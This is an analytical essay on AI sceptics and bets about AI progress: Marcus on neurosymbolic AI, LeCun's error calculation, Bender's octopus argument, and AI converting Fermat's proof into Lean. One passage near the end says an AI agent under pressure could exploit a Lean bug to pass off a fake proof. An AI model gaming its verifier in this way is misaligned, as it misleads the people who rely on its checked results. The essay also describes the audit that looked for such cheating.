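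A year later Marcus argued, in the essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, that OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had adopted his idea without admitting it. Their models o3 and Grok 4 can write and run code, and perform better when they do. Because code handles explicit symbols by exact rules, he considers a neural network that relies on it a neurosymbolic hybrid.

In a forum thread, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one programmer called Marcus's essay a surrender and said that if a Python interpreter was enough, the big companies had been "winning" by his method since 2022. Another accused him of retreating from "LLMs are the wrong approach" to a much weaker claim. Other readers then pointed to earlier writing that showed he had supported a hybrid approach before these models came out. In 2018 he had said that researchers did not need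 to abandon deep learning, only to treat it as one tool among many, and in 2022 he had described himself as a champion of "hybrid models". The accuser withdrew the charge.

It is less clear that o3 is the hybrid Marcus had in mind. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (April 2026) describes a division of labour in which neural networks recognise patterns and classical AI helps with planning and reasoning. His example is a Tufts University robot system that uses a symbolic planner to stack blocks in a version of the Tower of Hanoi. It was compared with relatives of language models adapted to control robots. With three blocks, it succeeded 95% of the time, and the best of the others 34%. With four blocks, which it had not been trained on, it succeeded 78% of the time and the others never did. It also used close to a hundredth of the energy.

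When o3 uses Python, the language model decides what to compute, writes the program and interprets the result, while Python only runs the program. So the language model does the planning, which Marcus had assigned to classical AI.

One can still reasonably argue that this is close enough. Marcus's complaint was that networks cannot apply a rule exactly to cases they have not seen. A model that writes a short program for the Tower of Hanoi has produced a rule with a variable in it that works for any number of disks. In 2018 he had called for integrating "microprocessor-like operations" into neural networks, and a code interpreter fits that description fairly well. In December 2024 he told Newton that any improvement in generative AI would probably come from something beyond more data and computing power. In a later post on X, Marcus denied that he saw the companies' use of symbolic tools as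 a failure, and cited his own newsletter on Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, titled "The biggest advance in AI since the LLM".

He seems to be right that tools make these systems more reliable, but tools cannot account for some of the results that critics most needed to explain. OpenAI's olympiad model scored 35 points without a code interpreter, seven more than the purpose-built hybrids scored the year before, though the comparison is rough because the problems were different. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had no tools in the planning tests. If symbols explain those successes, the network itself must have been processing them.

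### Astra's notation and the question of robustness

Marcus found what looked like an example in September 2026, in the shorthand that GPT-6 Astra invented to track the ARC-AGI-3 games. He called Astra "pretty impressive" and found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product built symbolic models of its surroundings, after he had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade.

According to the newsletter Latent Space, Chollet called the shorthand emergent, which would mean that nobody at OpenAI designed it. OpenAI has not said enough about Astra's training to establish whether that is true. Still, in ARC Prize's two main tests, the notation was text the model wrote for itself, and no separate reasoning program had to follow it.

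This gives some support to Marcus's view of what good reasoning looks like, but less to his view of how to get it. According to the description quoted in the forum thread, his 2001 book rejected the assumption that a large neural network could not also manipulate symbols, and outlined ways of organising one to do so. Astra looks like such a network. But Marcus has also urged researchers to build the symbolic part deliberately, and Astra's shorthand suggests that training can produce at least some of it without that. This gives some support to Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for his work on reinforcement learning, who told *Nature*, in the article that Scientific American carried, that adding a more manually crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake".

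The word "vindicating" is also questionable because Marcus took earlier models' failures as a sign that they lacked symbols and Astra's success as a sign that it had them. If his theory makes each outcome about as likely as rival theories do, neither outcome supports it. The theory would be stronger if Marcus specified beforehand which tasks a network without designed symbols cannot do.

His remarks about robustness come closer to that. He called the robustness of Astra's ability "THE key question", and expected it to perform best where answers can be checked and to have many problems in open-ended real-world tasks. The evidence since then mostly supports him. Live Science reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than its predecessor at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. The firm also measured a hallucination rate of 51%,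 down from 92% but still high. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the next version could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

None of this tests whether the symbolic models are robust. ARC-AGI-3 games keep the same rules throughout, so a more direct test would change one rule halfway through a game and check whether the system revised only the right line of its notes. A system that had merely written something resembling a model of the game would probably fail that test.

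Marcus wrote in *gpt 5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* (August 2025) that he would have been genuinely impressed by a system that went a week without users finding "boatloads of ridiculous errors". That is a demanding standard for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and he could be impressed without changing his mind. His bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage sets more precise conditions, but they concern what AI can do, so a hybrid system could meet them without contradicting his view.

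### LeCun's error calculation

LeCun's best-known technical argument fits on one line, and he presented it in talks in 2023. Each token that a model writes has some probability e of taking the answer off course. If the errors are independent, the chance that all n tokens are right is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a 1,000-token answer contains no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Reducing the error rate makes longer answers possible, but a long enough answer will still almost certainly fail. LeCun took this to be a defect of the whole approach of predicting one token after another.

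The arithmetic is correct. The trouble is the assumption that a wrong token ruins everything after it, which means that a model can never write "that can't be right" and go back. To see how much depends on this, give the model a probability r of getting back on course at each step after it has gone wrong. If pₙ is the chance of being on course after n tokens, then

pₙ₊₁ = pₙ(1 − e) + (1 − pₙ)r

A model that starts on course then has

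pₙ = r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

With r = 0 this is LeCun's formula again. With any repair at all, the second term dies away and the first one stays. The table uses an error rate of 1% and invented repair rates:

| Tokens | No repair | 1% chance of repair per step | 10% chance of repair per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 91% |

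This is only an illustration, since real errors are not independent and a model that has misunderstood a question may never notice. But it shows that the exponential collapse comes from assuming that errors are never corrected, not from writing one token at a time. Even if a model were ten times as likely to make an error as to correct one, its chance of being correct would settle at about 9% rather than fall to zero.

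Reasoning models cast doubt on the assumption that each extra token is just another chance to fail. DeepSeek-R1-Zero became more accurate as its answers got longer, though its training also changed the network, so its error rate per token may have fallen too. The released o3 is a cleaner case because users can make the same model reason for longer. It did better on ARC-AGI-1 at the medium setting than at the low one, but if the assumption were true, it should have done worse.

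LeCun's formula still describes tasks such as Apple's Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where a model may check a draft first but one wrong move in the final copy makes the answer wrong. To copy out 500 steps correctly nine times in ten, a model can make an error in only about one step in 4,700. The best models in Corrêa and colleagues' study wrote valid plans of several hundred steps, so they must have come close to that accuracy on some problems.

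A model also has to notice a mistake before it can repair it, and o1-preview often failed to notice its mistakes on long Blocksworld problems until it had an outside checker. LeCun had found a real weakness in the models of 2023, but training and checking could reduce it.

### LeCun's case in autumn 2026

LeCun has since left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. He uses the term for systems that learn how the physical world behaves, including causes and effects, so that they can predict an action's results before taking it. In July 2026 he was still describing language models as a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

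LeCun's view of what language models can do is now quite generous. He said in Seoul on 12 October that predicting the next word works very well in programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relayed a report in *The Korea Herald*. He said that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that nobody has built a robot that can do a job without being trained for it, or a car that drives itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours.

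This is hard to reconcile with the error calculation. Mathematical proofs are long and one false step can invalidate them, so by that calculation language models should do worst on them. If the models do well at mathematics, the argument from accumulating errors has failed where it should have been strongest.

"Predictable" is also a strange word for work such as Astra's disproof of a conjecture that Erdős had believed. LeCun may only mean that mathematics consists of separate symbols with checkable rules, whereas a video of a street contains endless detail that no system could predict pixel by pixel. That distinction is sensible and explains why mathematics was easier for these models than driving. But the explanation came after the results, and accepting it means giving up any general claim that predicting tokens cannot produce reasoning.

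He also has an argument about data, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reported on 30 November. A typical large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens. At three bytes each, this is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves deliver about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes

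A small child has taken in as much data through sight alone as a model gets from almost all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes from this that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The calculation does not establish this. The two totals are about equal, so they don't show that models are short of data, and a byte of video carries less information than a byte of text because each moment of vision closely resembles the one before. People born blind also grow up to reason as well as anyone else, which suggests that the amount of visual data is not what matters. He has a better point about the kind of data, since much of what a child knows about weight, balance and spilling milk is never written down, and a model may be unable to recover it from text.

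That point may well be right, and the Tufts results mildly support it. The robot-controlling models failed two times in three at moving three blocks in the right order, a puzzle that a text model can easily solve on paper. But many leading models now train on images as well as text, and the models that failed in the Tufts study combined vision, language and action. Even if text is not enough, concluding that language models are a dead end requires a further argument that adding visual and action data to them won't work.

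In these statements, LeCun comes closest to naming a result that would count against him when he points to the missing robots and cars. If a system built around a language model learned to drive in a few hours of practice, he would have a lot to explain. But he cited the missing robots and cars as evidence of a gap, and didn't promise to change his mind if they appeared. He could also fall back on his 2024 condition, "unless you change the architecture", because any model that could drive would probably contain some new component. To make his forecast testable, he would have to say which additions would turn a language model into a world model.

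### Bender and Koller's octopus

Bender's argument includes no forecast about driving or olympiads. Elizabeth Weil, who profiled her for *New York* magazine, calls Bender's 2020 article with Alexander Koller "the octopus paper", after its main thought experiment.

Bender and Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. Small talk goes well, because the octopus has seen plenty of it. But when the islander writes that a bear is attacking and she has only some sticks, and asks what to do, they say the octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

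They put the underlying point formally. Let E be the set of expressions in a language and I the set of things speakers may intend to communicate. Meaning is then a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Understanding an expression means recovering the intention that goes with it. Training only on text gives a system many expressions but none of the intentions, however much text is used.

Mystery Blocksworld, the disguised planning test, shows why scores have so little bearing on this. A solver can find the right plan without knowing whether "planet" means that a block is on the table, that a ship is in port or nothing at all. It only needs to know how the symbols relate to one another. A perfect score on this test, or in most of mathematics, would show that the solver had mastered those relations, but not that it knew what the symbols stood for.

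Evidence can undermine the octopus story more easily than the formal argument, because the story includes a prediction that the octopus will fail when the bear arrives. Bender and Koller tried a similar request on GPT-2 and got useless answers. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. One can reply that the internet is full of such advice and the messages on the cable were not, but then the example no longer distinguishes a system that understands from one that has read enough, and the formal argument has to stand without it.

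### What Bender says now, and the best reply

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, gave this view its popular name. A stochastic parrot strings words together according to how they usually combine, without reference to what they mean. Bender has not softened her view since reasoning models arrived. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), an interview published on 7 November, she says that readers imagine a mind behind a chatbot's text because that is how people understand one another's words, but that the chatbot has no mind. She also blames design choices, such as having the software call itself "I". She was speaking about products like ChatGPT, which by then ran on reasoning models, so her denial covers those models too.

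Bender also rejects the assumptions behind many of the tests. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that the field began from the "unfounded assumption" that learning and intelligence are computable. This is weaker than calling the assumption false, but anyone who doubts that intelligence is computable will not accept a computer's test score as proof of intelligence.

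A common response to Bender compares language models to people who lack one of the senses and still form concepts. In slides from 2026, she objects that the comparison demeans blind and deafblind people and that nobody has shown that language models resemble people in the relevant ways. She is plainly right on the second point. A deafblind person touches things, moves around and deals with other people, so the comparison shows nothing about a system that has only text.

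A better reply is that her argument no longer describes today's systems. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) points out that predicting the next token of internet text is only one stage in training today's models, and that the later stages were still new when critics coined the parrot label. Bender and Koller's own paper shows why this matters. In another thought experiment, a model reads all the Java code on GitHub but gets no compiler and no examples of what any program does. Someone then asks it to run a program. They argue that it could not know how, because nothing in its training connected the code to its effects.

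DeepSeek's training supplied that connection, because the reward for a program depended on what happened when it ran. In Bender and Koller's example, the meaning of a program is what the program does, so by their own standard a reasoning model can learn something about the meaning of code. They also allowed that a system might learn meaning if its training combined text with data that represented what speakers intend. Human ratings of a model's answers are arguably a limited form of such data, because they record whether an answer served the asker's purpose.

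How far this extends beyond code is uncertain. In lecture slides on the same argument, Bender notes that babies do not learn a language from television or radio alone and that interaction is the key. A program that marks a sum as right or wrong interacts with the model only in a very limited way, and it has no intentions for the model to discover. Agents get richer feedback, because they change a file or open a web page and then receive the result. In Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks*, one critic of the industry wrote that he was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" when describing such systems and now prefers the term "stochastic flocks".

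Bender and Koller define meaning through a speaker's intention, but a philosopher might reject that definition. On one familiar account, much of a word's meaning consists in its connections with other words, so someone who can use "prime number" correctly in every proof understands it without any further link to the world. If so, a model could understand a good deal of mathematics from text, but no experiment can determine which definition is correct.

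The question of what would change Bender's conclusion has two answers. The 2020 argument can stop applying to a system because of a change in its training, but not because of a test score. Researchers can therefore examine how much information about people's intentions the later stages of training contain. Her statement in November 2026 that there is no mind behind the text is broader. It is hard to think of any result on a written test that would count for or against it, since she holds that readers would supply the mind themselves however good the text was.

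## Forecasts and bets that put numbers on the doubt

Marcus, LeCun and Bender mostly left themselves room to explain whatever the models did next. A forecast with a probability and a date leaves much less. Someone who calls an olympiad gold medal "a long way off" can say later that three years is a long way. Someone who gave it 8% by 2025 can't, and if the same person later gives a different number, everyone can see how far the belief moved. (Nobody can measure Chollet's revised AGI forecast this way, because the press account of it gives no dates.)

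A bet is less precise, because it only sets a limit on what the bettor believes. On average, a bet pays off only if the chance of winning is at least

break-even chance = amount risked / (amount risked + amount to be won)

Someone who risks $300 to win $100 should be at least 75% sure of winning, but might be 99% sure. People also bet to attract attention or make a point, so even the 75% minimum is approximate.

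One outcome rarely shows that a forecast was bad, since an event with an 8% chance happens about one time in twelve. Comparing people who gave different probabilities to the same event is more informative, and is another use of the likelihood ratio.

### An olympiad gold medal by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks back at a tournament held in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on the subjects in question, and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. Four of the questions that now have answers concerned AI's results on tests. The participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

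| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplied together, the four ratios favour the experts by about 65 to 1. That exaggerates their advantage, because all four results reflect the same rapid progress in AI. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

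The tournament gives a baseline for judging language-model critics, though it was not a poll of them. A critic who thought in 2022 that an olympiad gold by 2025 was very unlikely agreed with both groups in the tournament.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who work on the dangers of advanced AI, had disagreed about the same event in November 2021. Their wider argument was about whether AI would progress smoothly or in jumps. Early in 2022 Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Treating Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%, the two possible outcomes give these ratios:

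- gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour
- no gold: 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1 in Christiano's favour

A reader who was undecided between Yudkowsky and Christiano should therefore have moved to 67% for Yudkowsky after a gold medal, or to 52% for Christiano without one. Christiano called the shift toward Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit", since one bit is a factor of two in the odds.

He also said how he would revise his other beliefs if he lost. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden and very fast rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. Few people in this dispute have said so precisely in advance how a result would change their views.

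The two men had described the bet's terms inconsistently, sometimes as a capability "by the end of 2025" and sometimes as an AI built before that year's contest. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, Christiano asked to use the second version. The market resolved to yes after Google and OpenAI announced their scores, and a commenter on Christiano's original post said he confirmed the resolution.

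A factor of two is modest evidence, and some readers thought it should count for even less because neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little. He had expected to learn little about the nature of intelligence from the bet, since he was mainly testing his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He had also given AI only a 4% chance of solving the contest's hardest problem, and that forecast held up better in 2025, when both systems failed on problem six.

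Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the 2025 gold was only an incremental advance, because earlier systems could already solve olympiad problems of easy to medium difficulty. This is consistent with the forecasters' surprise, because they made their predictions in 2021 and 2022, and much of the progress was known before July 2025. For instance, Google DeepMind's systems came within a point of gold in 2024, so anyone who revised a forecast then had less to revise a year later.

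### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Ten days after OpenAI announced o3, Marcus and Brundage published a bet, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by that date. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity chosen by Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity chosen by Marcus.

By the break-even formula, Brundage needed to be at least 91% sure of winning. Marcus needed only a 9% chance that AI would fall short, so even someone who expected AI to succeed could sensibly have taken his side. The odds therefore indicate a lot about Brundage's confidence but almost nothing about Marcus's doubts, and the two men added a note warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Each promised to donate his own stake whoever wins, so the result mainly decides who picks the charity.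 In January 2025, the 54 participants on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance, far below the 91% he needed to break even.

Judges acceptable to both men will decide. The question for them is whether a task is feasible at modest cost, with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort as a guide, even if nobody has tried it. Ten completely separate systems would not count. A rough assessment for December 2026 looks like this:

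| Task | State | What the judges would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow an unseen film and explain its plot and characters | Disputed | Whether one invented detail means failure |
| 2. Do the same for a new novel | Probably close | How reliable the answers must be |
| 3. Write engaging obituaries without made-up facts | Disputed | How rare mistakes must be |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve its puzzles | Probably close | Whether simple games are enough |
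| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Disputed | How rare mistakes must be |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from plain-language requests | Disputed | How to establish that no bugs remain |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Open | Literary quality |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Open | Dramatic quality |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Disputed | Whether solving a famous problem counts |
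| 10. Convert written proofs into a form a computer can check | Nearest to done, but disputed | Whether a few successes show that arbitrary proofs are possible |

The disagreement over the reading and writing tasks is mostly about reliability. Brundage's supporters can point out that models already summarise novels and draft briefs, and that forecasters on Metaculus gave AI a 99% chance of completing the novel task by 2030. Marcus's supporters can reply that the tasks' wording forbids made-up content, and that Artificial Analysis still found a high hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra. The firm measured that rate on its own test, not on obituaries or briefs, and a system that checked every citation might do much better. Still, the rate suggests that a model working alone would struggle to satisfy a strict panel.

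Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence on the fourth task. But "almost any" video game would include fast ones with large worlds, and success on small turn-based games doesn't show whether Astra can play those.

The models' best case on the ninth task is their solutions to famous open problems, three of which Bloom and Adamczewski called a watershed. But people chose the problems, and a paradigm shift usually changes which questions a field asks. The two creative tasks depend on the judges' taste, and success in mathematics has no bearing on them.

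Marcus and Brundage describe the first four tasks as ones we might expect ordinary adults to do, the next two as expert work, and the last four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. To reach eight tasks, AI has to do at least two of the last four. Even if the judges accept that AI can convert proofs, Brundage still needs it to produce a prize-calibre book or screenplay or make a Nobel-calibre discovery.

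That makes the bet a poor test of whether language models can reason. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", Marcus objected that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* complains that Marcus then turned to the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence than AGI. The complaint about difficulty is fair, but Marcus did not make the test harder after seeing Astra. The tasks had been public since 2024, and Brundage had agreed that completing eight of them would be strong evidence of generality.

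### Converting proofs for a computer

A Lean proof has to include every step, even those a written proof leaves for experts to fill in. In September 2026, Anthropic released a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and relied on a large body of earlier work.

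Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents converted a simplified version into Lean in 11 days, writing 13 million lines and using 29,500 intermediate theorems. A technical note from Anthropic adds that people commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, and that the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and no longer worked together well. The agents succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which, so that an agent can find a useful one to attempt next. It also stores a plain-language description of each theorem so that agents can find and reuse earlier work. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that the computing cost $300,000, based on the list price of a comparable model.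 That is well within the bet's guideline of $1 million.

This is a very impressive example for Brundage's side, but the bet requires more than one. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had raised concerns about the original wording. After he discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had devised the task, Marcus and Brundage changed the test to 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which must be converted. The proofs may use only results that formal libraries already contain or that a limited amount of extra reading would cover.

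The Fermat project was harder than any such paper is likely to be, because the agents had to build so much of the background themselves. A perfect score would still be difficult, since a system that converts 95% of papers has only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of converting 20 out of 20. Because Lean rejects incomplete proofs, the system could try again and improve its chances, but the judges would have to decide how many attempts to allow.

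Each side can cite OpenAI's October manuscripts, because many of their main results had Lean proofs by the end of November but more than half did not. In the Navier–Stokes case, the code does not match the paper. Even if the code proves the theorem, it is not a conversion of the written proof, so someone has to compare the two arguments before the judges can count such a case.

Lean can also have bugs. Days after the Fermat announcement, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported one that affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The company used it to make Lean accept a tiny fake proof of the same theorem. An agent under pressure to finish could in principle exploit a bug like this.

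Kevin Buzzard, the Imperial College London mathematician who leads a human project to formalize the theorem, had already looked for cheating in Anthropic's code. He compiled it himself, ran the standard checking tool and had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the roughly 100 flagged lines and found that they only defined a shortcut for writing proofs. He thinks a hack is extremely unlikely because the code plainly develops the mathematics the theorem needs.

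Converting proofs therefore looks feasible at the permitted cost, but a trial on 20 papers would be much better evidence than a single famous theorem. Some material for harder trials exists. According to *Formalising modern research mathematics in real time*, a page on Buzzard's Xena blog, his team has stated in Lean 50 important recent theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

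### Litt expects to lose

Litt's own bet shows a change of mind more clearly. In March 2025 he bet against Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, which makes training environments for AI. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms. By March 2030, AI would have to be able to write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals* was publishing in 2025, without detailed mathematical guidance and with at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt will judge whether it can.

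Litt bet that AI would fall short, giving Besiroglu 3-to-1 odds. At those odds, the bet was good for Litt only if he thought AI had at most a 25% chance. New Scientist's *Mathematics is undergoing the biggest change in its history* (2026) gives that maximum as his estimate.

He did not give up after the olympiad gold in July 2025. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, he noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He suggested that the obstacles to AI research included long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards, among other things. He acknowledged that AI might soon overcome some of these obstacles, or might already have done so.

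In February 2026, Litt wrote in *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, "I now expect to lose this bet," in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). If that means he gave AI more than a 50% chance, his odds had risen from at most 1 to 3 to better than even, so what he learned in those 11 months had multiplied them by at least three. The gold medal, by comparison, shifted the odds between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views by a factor of two.

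He said he had slowly brought his timelines forward over the year, and he did not credit any one result with changing his mind. He said he wrote the post because he had misjudged what existing models could do; the first round of First Proof took place in the same month. He thought the mistake had shown more in the tone of his comments than in their content, which had been largely cautious. That is a good argument for stating odds, because readers notice a dismissive tone even when each sentence is hedged.

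Litt kept some of his doubts. He didn't think models were yet as original as the best mathematicians, and he was unsure how well they could find analogies or guiding ideas. But he was sceptical that research contains anything mystical that a model could never do.

Other people were less sure that he would lose by much. The market on Besiroglu's question stood at 63% in April 2026. Results since then have mostly helped Besiroglu. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in June the best model got six or seven of First Proof's second ten problems basically right. Astra later solved some of Bloom's conjectures for under $1,500 each, so the $100,000 limit may not matter much. But people had selected those problems, and a first-rate paper also needs a question worth asking.

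Litt is both a bettor and the judge, which is awkward. But he said early on that he expects to lose, which is reassuring because it makes it harder for him to rely on a technicality later.

Besiroglu has himself conceded a bet in which he took the other side. In 2022, he and Matthew Barnett bet against people who thought dangerously powerful AI might be only a few years away, in a post titled *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. Barnett announced in November 2022 that he would probably lose, and conceded in March 2023. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023. Dated notes at the top of the post record these changes.

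### What Buzzard gave up and what he kept

Buzzard's revisions are harder to measure because he made his predictions without odds. In the abstract for his October 2024 talk, *Can AI do mathematics?*, Buzzard (2024) told research mathematicians that they could "currently sleep easy" but also asked for how long. In April 2025 he wrote on the Lean community forum that the language-model answers he had seen in December were "abysmal". They were answers to problems from the Putnam, an American university competition. Google DeepMind's 2024 olympiad success had used Lean, and he argued that further progress required a trusted verifier.

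Three months later, two systems won gold with proofs in ordinary prose. This went against his claim that progress required a verifier, at least for contest problems. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes his response that when he reached Cambridge with his own gold medal, he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". That is a sensible warning that olympiad success may not extend to research, but it doesn't defend his claim about verifiers.

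Buzzard's most specific doubt was about formalization. In *Accelerating mathematics* (Buzzard, 2026), he wrote early that year that people were still doing essentially all of this work. He was especially worried about definitions. If a model leaves one condition out of a complicated definition, the code may still compile but describe the wrong thing. To trust an AI's definition of a reductive group, an object in advanced algebra, he wanted a formal proof of the theorem that classifies such groups. He judged that AI alone was "simply not up to this task".

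The Fermat proof appeared about seven months later. Buzzard, who had received £1 million to work on the theorem for five years, called his post about it "Anthropic has beaten me to it". Xena's *FLT* notes that Anthropic had completed the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalize. Buzzard now expects mathematicians to start formalizing new research as it appears, a large change from what he wrote at the start of the year.

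He conceded much less about discovery. He had already been 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct, and he wrote that Anthropic's version "adds nothing" to the mathematics. This is consistent with his earlier position, because converting a known argument doesn't require finding a new one.

Part of his worry about definitions also still applies. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated using only whole numbers, addition and powers, so people can easily check that Lean proved the right statement, even if some definitions used in the proof may be strange. Many modern conjectures can't be stated without complicated definitions. If one of those definitions is wrong, a model could produce a valid proof of the wrong statement, as critics say happened with OpenAI's Yang–Mills claim.

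People also have to review the new code before others can build on it. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, had more than 2,000 submissions waiting early in 2026 and around 3,000 by September. Mathlib does not accept AI reviews, and its reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-written code because most of it has been poor.

### How opinion swung during 2025

Litt and Buzzard each shifted their views in one direction over more than a year, while wider opinion moved back and forth. In an episode recorded in January 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) recalled that expected timelines to transformative AI became much shorter in early 2025, after o1 and o3. He said they lengthened again in the second half of the year and ended up longer than before the reasoning models appeared.

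Opinion became more cautious after the olympiad gold in July 2025, which is odd if people were responding to these results alone. A reader would have concluded from statements collected that March that the critics were in retreat, but from those collected in November that they had been right. Litt's reversal came only weeks after Wiblin described the more cautious mood.

Early in the year, after OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath, Elliot Glazer, the benchmark's main developer, told a colleague in AI policy that he expected the model to win an olympiad gold medal easily. Within months the colleague wrote, in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, that they had both overreacted. The smaller o3-mini had scored 20% on the same benchmark, and people could try that model. Both o3-mini and the released version of o3 then did badly on the proofs of the USA Mathematical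 Olympiad. Glazer had been wrong about o3, but another OpenAI model reached the gold-medal score that July.
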